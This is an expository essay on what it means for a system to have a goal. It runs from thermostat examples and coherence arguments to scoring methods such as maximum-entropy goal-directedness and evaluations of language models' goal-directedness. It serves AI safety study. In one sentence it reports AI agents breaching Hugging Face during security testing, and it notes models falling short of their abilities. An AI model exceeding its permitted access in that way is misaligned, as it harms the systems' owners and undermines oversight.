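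Moving the boundary can change the answer. Suppose the owner of the example house can't spend more on fuel, and the price of fuel rises by a third. On 30°F days the owner turns the dial down from 70°F to 60°F. The heater now runs 30% of the time instead of 40%, so the fuel bill stays the same. If the system is the thermostat, heater and house, the change of setting is a disturbance from outside, and the room temperature stays constant between such changes. If the system also includes the owner, and we watch it for several years, the bill stays constant and the temperature varies. Someone who observed the whole household and attributed its goal to the thermostat would wrongly conclude that the thermostat controls spending.

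Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude from choices like this that a system has agency only relative to a "reference frame", which must first specify the system's boundary. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can sensibly count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. They call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it well. But even an arbitrary boundary has definite consequences. Once we have drawn it around the household, it is a fact about the household that the bill stays the same when fuel prices rise.

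Drawing the boundary around an agent too narrowly can hide a goal. Kenton and colleagues show this with a common design for learning systems, in which one component, the critic, predicts the reward for each action, and another, the actor, picks the action with the highest predicted reward. In a heating system, the critic might predict how close to 70°F each heater setting will bring the room. Together, the two components push the room towards 70°F, and modelling them as a single agent shows this. If we model only the critic as an agent and treat the actor as fixed machinery, the critic's goal is to make accurate predictions. A standard analysis would then imply that the system isn't trying to influence the temperature.

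Leaving out a variable causes a similar mistake. If the true goal is missing from the list of variables, Kenton and colleagues' method identifies its direct cause as the goal. For example, if the list for the thermostat leaves out the curve of the metal strip, the method identifies the surrounding air temperature as the goal. Bending the strip with a magnet would reveal the mistake, because the thermostat would then keep the air at a different temperature.

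## Checking that the definition excludes something

Once an observer has drawn a boundary around a system and listed its variables, it should still be possible to conclude that the system has no goal. The natural definition of having a goal as maximising some utility function never allows this, because everything that acts then has a goal, including a thermostat that someone has wired backwards. Taylor argued from examples in 1950 that the feedback definition was too broad, whereas there is a proof that the utility definition is too broad.

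### Why every policy maximises something

Call the full record of what a system senses and does its history. For any policy, we can define a utility function over complete histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

A system that follows the policy takes only the prescribed actions, so it scores 1. No history scores more than 1, so the policy maximises U.

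The proof works even if the weather is random, because the system scores 1 in any weather. But it assumes that the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same action for the same history. If a system chooses by tossing a coin, we can count the tosses as part of what it senses, so that the history still determines its next action.

The proof also lets utility depend on both actions and their results, and makes the score all or nothing. A function that gave one point for each prescribed action wouldn't always work. Suppose turning the heater on once at the wrong moment would prevent a fault that shuts the thermostat down for a month. This would lose one point and gain thousands, so the thermostat's actual policy, which never does it, would not be the best one.

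The backwards thermostat turns the heater off below 69°F and on above 71°F, and leaves it unchanged in between. On a 30°F day, the example house cools towards 30°F if it starts at 68°F, and warms towards 130°F if it starts at 72°F. The table shows three short histories, with readings about 20 minutes apart, and gives each history's scores under the functions built from the two policies.

| History | Function built from the ordinary policy | Function built from the backwards policy |
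|---|---|---|
| 68°F, heater on; 70°F, on; 72°F, off | 1 | 0 |
| 68°F, heater off; 67°F, off; 66°F, off | 0 | 1 |
| 68°F, heater on; 70°F, off; 69°F, off | 0 | 0 |

Each thermostat gets a perfect score from its own function. By this definition, the backwards one is just as good at achieving its goal as the ordinary one.

The best-known example is a robot that just twitches, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used in a 2018 essay. Fernandez (2019) explains in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* that the robot maximises only the function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches actually bring about and 0 to everything else. It does not maximise how much or how long it twitches.

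### Coherence arguments

Shah was responding to a line of thought about very intelligent machines that starts from "coherence arguments". AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates these with fruit. Suppose you prefer an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. If you have an apple, you would pay a tiny amount to swap it for a quince, then again to swap the quince for a pear, and again to swap the pear for an apple. You would end up with an apple, as before, but less money. According to coherence arguments, anyone who avoids all such predictable losses must be maximising expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A superintelligent machine would presumably avoid such losses, so some people inferred that it would pursue goals and that this would make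 it dangerous.

The proof invalidates this inference. Grace (2021) explains why in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, despite disagreeing with Shah about how much follows. Any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, and not all behaviour is dangerous, so we can't conclude that a machine is dangerous just because it maximises expected utility.

It is also hard to show that anyone actually makes these losses. In Grace's example, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't cheated her, because she wanted the trip. If utility can depend on whole histories, someone could equally want a particular series of fruit swaps.

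We can predict nothing about a system from the fact that it can be described as a maximiser. Fernandez compares such a description to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it, which would fit any event.

The proof affects only definitions that let us choose any utility function we like. The thermostat may still have a goal, and a definition based on behaviour can still exclude some systems. Flint's definition, for example, excludes a satellite that stays in whatever orbit someone nudges it into, even though the satellite, like any other system, maximises some utility function. The proof also doesn't make goal-directed AI unlikely. Shah thinks that people will probably build it, and objects only to deriving this from mathematics.

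### Counting only outcomes

One reply is that utility should depend on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them. This does exclude some behaviour. Suppose the only things that count are the room temperature at the end of the day and the fuel left in the tank, and that more fuel is always better. On a 60°F day, a controller that heats the room from 60°F to 70°F and then lets it cool back to 60°F maximises nothing, because leaving the heater off would have produced the same temperature and saved fuel. (We do have to assume something about fuel. Otherwise we could give every outcome the same score, and every policy would maximise that function.)

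How much the restriction excludes depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If the thermostat keeps a log of every time the heater goes on or off, the log is part of the outcome. We can then assign 1 to outcomes in which the log matches the policy and 0 to all others, and the original proof applies again. A complete physical description of the world will often contain similar records. "Outcome" therefore has to mean something coarse, such as temperature and fuel, and someone has to decide which features to include.

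The restriction also excludes some goals that people have. The traveller wanted a trip to Paris, which isn't the same as wanting to end up in any particular place. But the restriction doesn't exclude a rock. A rock can do only one thing, so it maximises every utility function, including those that depend only on outcomes.

### Requiring a simple goal

The function in the proof looks contrived because it contains the whole policy, but allowing only simple utility functions would not exclude the twitching robot. A commenter on Shah's essay suggested a function that the robot maximises and that takes one line to write. It gives 1 point for twitching at the first step, 1/3 of a point at the second, 1/9 at the third and so on. At any step, all the later twitches together are worth only half as much as the current one, so they could not make up for missing it.

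Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed comparing the complexity of the goal with the complexity of the policy. The complexity of a program here includes its length and the time and memory it needs. Kosoy's measure is, roughly:

g = complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the utility function − complexity of the assumptions about the environment

A policy's "goal-directed intelligence" is the largest g that anyone can get by choosing a utility function and assumptions for it. A high g means that the goal is easy to state but hard to achieve. The function from the proof is about as complex as the policy it contains, so it gives a g of about 0. The one-line function for the robot gives no higher g, because a program that always twitches also takes one line.

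The essay *Goals and short descriptions* gives an example of this, a program that learns to leave mazes. The program receives the same small penalty on every square except the exit. Listing one of four moves for each square takes 20,000 bits in a maze with 10,000 squares and 2 million bits in a maze with a million squares, but the goal of reaching the exit takes no longer to state in the larger maze. As the essay points out, saying that an agent's goal is to exit mazes gives a short description of what it does in many environments. But a program that searches for the exit can also be short, which is one reason to count time and memory as well as length.

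Shah replies that people who appeal to simple goals have assumed their conclusion. If we suppose that a machine cares about something simple, we can use coherence arguments to work out how it should pursue it, but we have already supposed that it has a goal. Being very intelligent doesn't logically require caring about anything. For example, a machine might predict the future very accurately without its predictions affecting what it does.

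This is a good answer to someone who infers goals from intelligence, but it isn't an objection to putting simplicity in a definition, because a definition can stipulate what counts. Kosoy's condition does exclude things, and whether a particular machine meets it is a question of fact. The thermostat probably doesn't meet it, because its policy consists of two comparisons, which are no more complex than a statement of the goal together with a description of how houses respond to heat. Other researchers have built related ideas into formal scores, including the one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

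### Pressure towards having goals

Grace accepts the proof but thinks people have concluded too much from it. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out, and forecasting AI depends on those probabilities. Grace also argues that a system can look coherent from outside while its internal preferences conflict.

Grace illustrates this with an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership whose extra classes it can't use. Someone could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But if it has only preferences for a better membership and for more money, and weighs them differently each time, then it has wasted a dollar a week by its own standards.

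If the program can detect and correct this, its behaviour will change. Grace expects its existing preferences to become more consistent, and thinks it much less likely that the program will come to value that series of purchases for its own sake. It would also waste less, and so more effectively pursue whatever it prefers. Its developers might make the same correction, or a more consistent competitor might replace it.

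However, something has to make the correction. Suppose someone leaves an air conditioner set to 65°F running in the example house on a 50°F day, and it removes 8°F an hour. The room settles at about 70°F with both machines running all the time. Without the air conditioner, the heater would have to run only 20% of the time. Neither machine can detect the conflict or change its own setting, so both will keep running until the owner notices.

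AI Impacts lists similar conditions. The system must detect its incoherence, stand to lose enough from it to matter, be motivated by that loss and be able to alter its own preferences. Otherwise, someone with power over the system has to change them. AI Impacts says that, for all anyone knows, the pressure towards coherence may be so weak that it is often irrelevant. Grace mentions that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

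Grace and Shah later discussed this and found that they largely agreed. The pressure Grace describes acts on systems that already have goals in a weak sense, and may make them pursue those goals consistently. Shah mainly doubted the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all.

In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky rejected its argument. When developers train a system by grading its results, strategies that go in circles get low grades and training removes them. Training would also remove an overwhelming preference for some arbitrary history of fruit swaps. Yudkowsky connects this with the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents during security testing, which Underhill (2026) covers in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

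Another commenter replied that this supplies the missing premise but doesn't show that the argument works without it. The first part of the argument for danger is that outcomes are what matter to the machine, and the second is that a very capable machine of this kind will behave dangerously. Training on results is a good reason to believe the first part, but it is a fact about how developers train their systems and doesn't follow from rationality.

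The same commenter imagined a classroom stock market where the pupils don't care about ending up with play money but love making prices match funny numbers like 666. Easy profits would be everywhere, and nobody would take them. Someone objected that those pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to traders with more coherent strategies. That seems right if the class contains such traders and if losing money limits what the other pupils can do. Both conditions are again facts about the situation.

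An account of which systems are likely to acquire goals doesn't define what it is to have one. Yudkowsky may well be right about what to expect from systems that developers train on results, but his account doesn't cover thermostats, which aren't trained.

### When mentioning a goal helps

Fernandez agrees with Shah that every system maximises some utility function, but thinks what matters is whether modelling the system as a maximiser is a good idea.

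Treating a system as goal-directed could be a good idea because it saves time. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle work through its code on paper to find its next move, but would usually do better to ask which move would help it win. Or it could be a good idea because it gives a shorter description. To predict the twitching robot, someone could write a program that models the whole world and works out which movements maximise the robot's utility function. A program that prints "twitch" over and over would be shorter and predict just as well, so the robot isn't goal-directed by this standard, and neither is a bottle cap.

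Shah replied that this can't support an argument for AI risk. For many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One response was that the definition should also cover mice, which aren't dangerous, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. This answers the point about danger, but the definition still implies that a laptop has a goal relative to its owner and none relative to the person who repairs it.

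Using the length of the shortest description largely avoids that problem. The length depends on the programming language, but Fernandez notes that switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for a chess program, but the rival descriptions of a thermostat are only a few words long, so whether the thermostat has a goal could depend on the choice of language.

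Another commenter raised a further practical objection. To find out whether a proposed AI system is best modelled as a maximiser, we would have to work out a lot of its behaviour, and by then we could probably see directly whether it was going to deceive us.

Yudkowsky had proposed a similar condition in 2008, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Mentioning a goal in a description of what a system does is worthwhile only if it makes the whole description shorter, including the part that states the goal. A mind might have wanted 30 coin flips to land in a particular random-looking sequence, but specifying that sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, the same as listing the results, so mentioning the goal doesn't shorten the description.

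If the coin lands heads every time, "the coin wants to land heads" is much shorter than a list of a thousand results. Yudkowsky therefore adds a second condition, that no better description exists that leaves out goals. The coin fails this condition because "the coin always lands heads" is a better description and doesn't mention a goal.

By these standards, goals are most useful when we can't predict the steps of a process in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. A player facing a much stronger chess program can predict the result of the game but not the moves. By contrast, we can use the slope at each point to predict the path of a ball rolling down a rugged mountain, but if we assume it is heading for the bottom, we will be wrong when it gets stuck in a hollow.

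### One mechanism is enough

The two conditions exclude the robot, the bottle cap and the coin, but unfortunately they also exclude the thermostat. "The switch closes below 70°F" is about as short as "it aims at 70°F" and doesn't mention a goal. To describe the room instead of the switch, we can say that the room stays near 70°F, just as we can say that the coin always comes up heads.

To predict the room's temperature from the rule for the switch, we also need to know how powerful the heater is and how fast the house loses heat. "It aims at 70°F" leaves out those two facts, but the prediction is right only when it is between −30°F and 70°F outside. Once we add those limits, this description is no shorter than the one based on the switch.

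The philosopher Jonathan Bennett defends this exclusion on principle in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. The paper is about explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires, but much of its argument also applies to goals in the broad sense. Bennett thinks a thermostat illustrates the structure of such explanations fairly well, since it "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will achieve this, and closes the switch. But the switch in Bennett's example closes at 66°F and opens at 70°F, which accounts for everything the thermostat does without mentioning a goal of 68°F. Bennett concludes that the explanation by beliefs and desires is false when a single mechanism covers all the same behaviour.

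Bennett thinks it is legitimate to explain behaviour by its goal when the explanation unites behaviour that no single mechanism covers. An animal looking for food may run, climb, dig or keep still, and it may be responding to a smell, a sound or a movement. It isn't credible that one mechanism covers all these cases and nothing the animal does for other reasons. Yet we can group them as attempts to get food and predict that the animal will somehow go after a particular rabbit.

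A chameleon catching a fly also seems to be pursuing a goal. If a simple causal link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement turned out to explain the whole pattern, Bennett expects that thoughtful people would react with "Oh, so that's all it was!" The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature shouldn't be disqualified from having a goal just because it has only one way of catching flies. Bennett replied that such a creature would still count as pursuing a goal if it made its one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of clue. If it made only one kind of movement and responded to only one kind of stimulus, Bennett sees no strong intuition that it has thoughts and wants.

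The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that discovering a mechanism could disqualify a creature from such explanations. Bennett answered that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows about it. Yudkowsky's condition, by contrast, does depend on the observer. Yudkowsky writes that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict human brains as if they were machinery, without needing to mention human goals. If failing the condition meant having no goal, people would lose their goals whenever such an observer appeared. So it is better to treat the condition as a test of when goals are worth mentioning.

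Bennett's condition is a matter of degree. Suppose we give the thermostat a second heater, a motor that closes the windows and another that lowers the blinds, and it uses whichever will work. The statement that it will somehow get the room back to 70°F then covers several mechanisms, and more with each device we add. Bennett would call explanation by goals "so-so" in cases like this, and would welcome it for a system with thousands of mechanisms.

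The route program is a more awkward case for the claim that every optimisation process has a goal. Its single mechanism is to keep only the swaps that shorten the route, and describing this takes about as few words as stating the goal. Knowing the goal does save time, since we can predict a short route without following thousands of swaps. But if having a goal depends on which description is shortest, we have no more reason to attribute one to the program than to the thermostat. Many optimisation algorithms are equally simple, so a condition meant to stop the definition from covering everything also excludes some of the processes the definition was supposed to cover.

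We could instead exclude the coin without considering length, by using Sommerhoff's requirement that the response vary to suit the circumstances. A coin with heads on both sides lands heads however someone tosses it, and it does nothing different on different tosses to bring this about. The thermostat, however, runs the heater more in colder weather. The requirement therefore excludes the coin and the twitching robot but keeps the thermostat. A thermostat can then have a goal even though we could describe it perfectly well without mentioning one.

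## Scoring how well a goal explains behaviour

Someone who knows that a thermostat aims at 70°F can predict much of what it will do, though someone who knows how its switch works could make the same predictions. Several researchers have tried to measure how much knowing the goal helps with prediction, which makes having a goal a matter of degree. Their scores differ mainly in what they compare the goal-based predictions with. One uses a mechanical rule for the same system and another uses only random guessing, and the thermostat scores much higher on the second.

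### The intentional stance

The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting a system. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics to work out, for example, how far a thermostat's metal strip will bend. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thermostat works as its makers intended, and so predicts that the contact will close at 69°F. Someone taking the intentional stance predicts a system by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" (Dennett, quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg's 2018 paper *Agents and Devices*). Bennett's description of what the thermostat "wants" and "thinks" is an example. Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing such states when doing so helps to predict behaviour. An observer can therefore use mental terms to make predictions without believing that the thermostat has a mind.

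The computer scientist Rich Sutton turned this into a definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, which leaves open what a goal is. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a page of notes on a 2016 essay, explains that Sutton follows Dennett in locating the goal in the relation between a system and its observer. The resident of a house understands the thermostat best by its goal, but a technician repairing it needs to know the mechanism. In a later wording, given in mkschleg's *sutton2020john*, a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

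The goal then exists for one observer and not for the other, as with the laptop and the person who repairs it. Anyone who wants a score has to first specify what the observer knows, how fast the observer can calculate and what the observer wants to predict.

### Goals against mechanical rules

Orseau, McGill and Legg treat the choice of stance as a statistical comparison. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps its inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a utility function that it maximises, with some mistakes. The observer works out how probable the system's recorded behaviour would be under each kind of description, then applies Bayes' rule. If both kinds start out equally likely:

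probability of agent = P(record | agent) / (P(record | agent) + P(record | device))

Each kind of description covers many possible rules or goals, and the observer averages over all of them. A description therefore scores badly if it works only with one very particular rule or goal.

A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is the opposite case. It can play well without searching ahead, just by reacting to the position on the board. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short.

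Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, because the rule for its switch and the statement of its goal are about equally simple.

The formulas can classify a thermostat as an agent or a device for the same behaviour, depending on how many goals are considered possible. Suppose a thermostat takes 100 readings, half at 69°F and half at 71°F, and always turns the heater on at 69°F and off at 71°F. The device description estimates how often the heater is on at each temperature separately. If every frequency of "on" is treated as equally likely at the start, this record has a probability of 1/51 × 1/51, or about 1 in 2,600. The agent description estimates only how reliably the system pursues its goal, which gives 1/101, but it must also divide that probability among the possible goals. With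 four candidate temperatures, including 70°F, the result is about 1 in 400, so the thermostat is probably an agent, by about 6 to 1. If the candidates are all the whole degrees from 1°F to 100°F, the result is about 1 in 10,000, and the thermostat is probably a device, by about 4 to 1.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small maze with four coloured balloons. Devices chose each move from the triangle's last move and what was directly in front of it. Agents took the shortest route to one of the balloons, with occasional wrong moves. In the table, "misfit" is minus the natural logarithm of the record's probability, so lower is better, and a misfit one point lower means the record is about 2.7 times as probable.

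| What the triangle did | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
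| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The third row is encouraging because a definition of goal-directedness should include systems that pursue a goal badly. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but the odds still favour an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because reactions to walls don't easily explain its rough progress towards a hard-to-reach balloon.

The last two rows show how much the result depends on the descriptions the observer supplies. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals. Otherwise, the agent description would have a misfit of 92.1 and the triangle would count as a device. Bayes' rule favours the better of the two descriptions even when both fit poorly, as they do for the random triangle. Expecting a fair choice among four directions at every step would give that triangle a misfit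 of 138.6, lower than either description does.

The list of device rules would be less arbitrary if it included every rule a computer could follow, with more weight on shorter programs. But a program that contains a goal and a planner is also a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device description could never score much worse than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, since planning takes time. Almost everything may then look like an agent, because their agent descriptions aren't penalised for planning time. To compensate, they suggest a heavier penalty for complicated goals.

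### Goals against guessing

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which is the amount by which knowing a goal improves predictions of a system's behaviour over random guessing. The score does not compare the goal with a mechanical explanation, so a thermostat's simple mechanism does not lower its score.

The calculation starts with a causal model, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A simple model of one heating decision includes the starting temperature (too cold or too warm, with equal probability), the heater setting (on or off), and the final temperature (near 70°F or not). The starting temperature affects the heater setting, and both affect the final temperature. The observer labels the heater setting as the decision and proposes a utility function, such as 1 if the room ends up near 70°F and 0 if it doesn't.

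The next step is to work out what behaviour this goal predicts. Predicting only perfect behaviour would be too strict, since a system may pursue a goal incompetently. So for every average utility that some policy could achieve, the observer takes the most random policy that achieves it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) This assumes how successful the system is and as little else as possible. The result is a set of policies, from one that always gets the room near 70°F to one that never does. The score comes from whichever policy in the set best predicts the system:

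score = highest average of [log₂ (predicted probability of the action taken) − log₂ (1 / number of options)]

If the system makes several decisions, their scores add up. The average is over what the system actually does. With base-2 logarithms, the score is in bits.

For a single decision, each policy in the set chooses an action with probability proportional to e raised to the power β × (expected utility of that action), where β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the policy is random. As β rises, the policy picks the better action more often, and when β is negative it picks the worse one more often than the better one.

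| How often the heater setting is right | Best β | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Infinite | 1 bit |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 bits |
| 50%, at random | 0 | 0 bits |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.53 bits |
| Never | Minus infinite | 1 bit |

In the second row, the best prediction gives the right setting a probability of 0.9. The average logarithm is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or −0.47. A random guess would get −1, so the score is the difference, 0.53 bits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does the same calculation for a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, which comes to 0.28 bits.

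The last row describes a thermostat wired backwards. It gets a perfect score for the goal of 70°F, because always doing the wrong thing is as predictable as always doing the right thing. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges this and suggests making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. The backwards thermostat would then score −1 bit for the goal of 70°F and +1 bit for the goal of being at any other temperature. This seems to describe fairly which way it pushes the room, but it doesn't show that the ordinary thermostat settles at one temperature while the backwards one goes to either extreme.

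Doubling every utility doesn't change the score, because halving β gives the same policies. The score is 0 for any outcome that the decision can't affect. It can be higher in larger problems, because more decisions give more evidence, so totals are hard to compare between problems. A thermostat that takes a reading every minute can score up to 60 bits in an hour, while one that takes a reading every five minutes can score at most 12, even if the rooms are equally comfortable.

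### When nobody knows the goal

If the goal is unknown, the observer chooses the variables that the goal might concern, tries every utility function over them and keeps the highest score. The observer leaves out the system's own actions, because every policy maximises some utility function over those. A language model's actions are the text it produces, so scoring it on that text tells us very little.

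Leaving out actions doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the variable is the room's final temperature and the heater's switch has jammed on. The jammed heater perfectly fits the goal of making the room as hot as possible, so it scores 1 bit, the same as a working thermostat. Sommerhoff's requirement that the response vary to suit the circumstances would exclude the jammed heater, but this score doesn't include that requirement.

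A theorem shows that if a system can affect next week's temperature only through tomorrow's, its score for tomorrow's temperature is at least as high as its score for next week's. An observer who suspects a long-term goal can therefore look for signs of it in the system's earlier effects.

To calculate the score for a known goal, an algorithm starts with a guess at β and finds the policy that β predicts, working back from the last decision to the first. It then compares that policy's average utility with the system's, raising β if the system does better and lowering it if the system does worse, until the two averages match. For an unknown goal, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well as β. This search can miss the best utility function, so its result is only a lower bound.

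*Measuring Goal-Directedness* tests both algorithms in CliffWorld, a game played on a 4-by-10 grid. The player starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without stepping on the cliff squares between them, while a wind often blows it towards the cliff. The player gains 10 points for reaching the goal square, loses 10 for stepping on a cliff square and loses 1 for any other square. The results are in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

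The first experiment mixed wrong moves into the best policy. Policies with error rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 scored 2.4, 0.20 and 0.008 nats when measured against the game's own rewards. They scored 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 nats when the algorithm searched for the utility function itself.

The size of the gap at the lowest error rate probably depends on the kind of mistake the player makes. Policies in the maximum-entropy set make mistakes that lose a lot of utility less often than mistakes that lose a little, but a player that errs at random is as likely to step onto the cliff as anywhere else. A utility function produced by the algorithm doesn't have to penalise the cliff so heavily. Both scores depend on an assumption about how agents make mistakes. Orseau and colleagues assumed random mistakes, so their agents would probably have fitted this player better.

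The second experiment used the best policy but widened the goal from one square to two, three and four. The scores against the game's rewards were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 nats. They mostly fell because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The scores for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 36 because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour also fitted a narrower goal. With a single goal square, the search for an unknown goal found a score of only 34.3, so it missed an explanation at least as good as the game's rewards.

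### Goals picked at random

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two probabilities instead of looking for the best-fitting goal. They take the probability of getting a policy by picking a goal at random and finding a near-optimal policy for it, then divide by the probability of getting the same policy by picking a policy at random.

In the heating decision, the room can end up colder than 70°F, near 70°F or hotter, and we can rank these results in six ways. The thermostat's policy is best for the two rankings with 70°F at the top, so its probability of being best is 1/3. Picking one of the four possible policies at random has a 1/4 chance of producing it, and dividing 1/3 by 1/4 gives a ratio of 1.33. The backwards thermostat also gets 1.33, because its policy is best for the two rankings with 70°F at the bottom. A heater that is always on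 gets 0.67, because its policy is best only for the ranking in which hotter is always better. Unlike the maximum-entropy score for an unknown goal, this ratio is lower for the always-on heater than for the working one.

Xu and Rivera also consider "sparse" goals, which reward only a few outcomes. They count policies that suit sparse goals as more goal-directed, because pursuing such goals should take more foresight. A thermostat never looks ahead, so it would not count as more goal-directed on this basis.

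The exact ratios are hard to calculate for larger systems, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to estimate them. In one test, they generated 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, found optimal policies for half and gave the rest random ones. The most useful feature for telling the two groups apart was whether a policy stayed in the same state instead of moving on. In another test, they trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B to solve maths problems, grading either a single randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer or all of them. A classifier could distinguish the two kinds of model from their internal activity, even for models trained on a different set of problems. This is good evidence that grading a single token has a detectable effect on a model, but Xu and Rivera assumed, rather than tested, that this effect is goal-directedness.

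### Testing language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model with itself. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". A model that fails because it lacks the ability can still be fully goal-directed, so they divide what it achieves by what its abilities would allow:

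goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result)

Suppose a model's task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. If random choices give an average height of 15 cm, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. By this formula, the thermostat on the −50°F day scores 1 even though the room is 20°F too cold, because the heater can't do any better.

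The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. Another gave the heights and asked for two towers as close in height as possible. A third also required the model to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues also tested each model separately on each part of the work, such as estimating a single block's height, to find out what it was capable of. They then simulated how well it would do overall if it performed every part as well as it had in those separate tests.

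They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in March and April 2025, all now well behind the leading systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full marks. Most of the others fell clearly short on some tasks, though no task involved more than five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers.

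The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and the order was similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Ability didn't explain this order, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but no better than the others when they also had to plan. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

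A model might be good at measuring and building but lack the skill to notice, partway through a long job, that the measurements matter. Its failure would then not show a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right plan, and a separate test ruled out text length as the cause. These findings make a lack of effort more plausible, at least for a model that mentions the extra measurements and then skips them.

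A low score may also mean that a model has other goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would compete with careful measuring. Their score measures how far a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, so it can't be used to discover what other goals the model has.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through mazes it could see in full, and compared each step with the best possible step. On average, 97% of its steps were optimal in mazes 7 squares wide and 79% in mazes 15 squares wide. Rotating a maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

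They then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When there was no door, so the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong steps took it closer to the key. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many wrong steps would lead towards the key by chance and the model made few of them. But when two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

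They also argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a wrong step reflects a lack of goal-directedness. When they decoded a rough map of the maze from the model's internal activity, about 58% of its wrong steps were correct according to that map.

### What depends on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They support this with problem cases for the maximum-entropy score.

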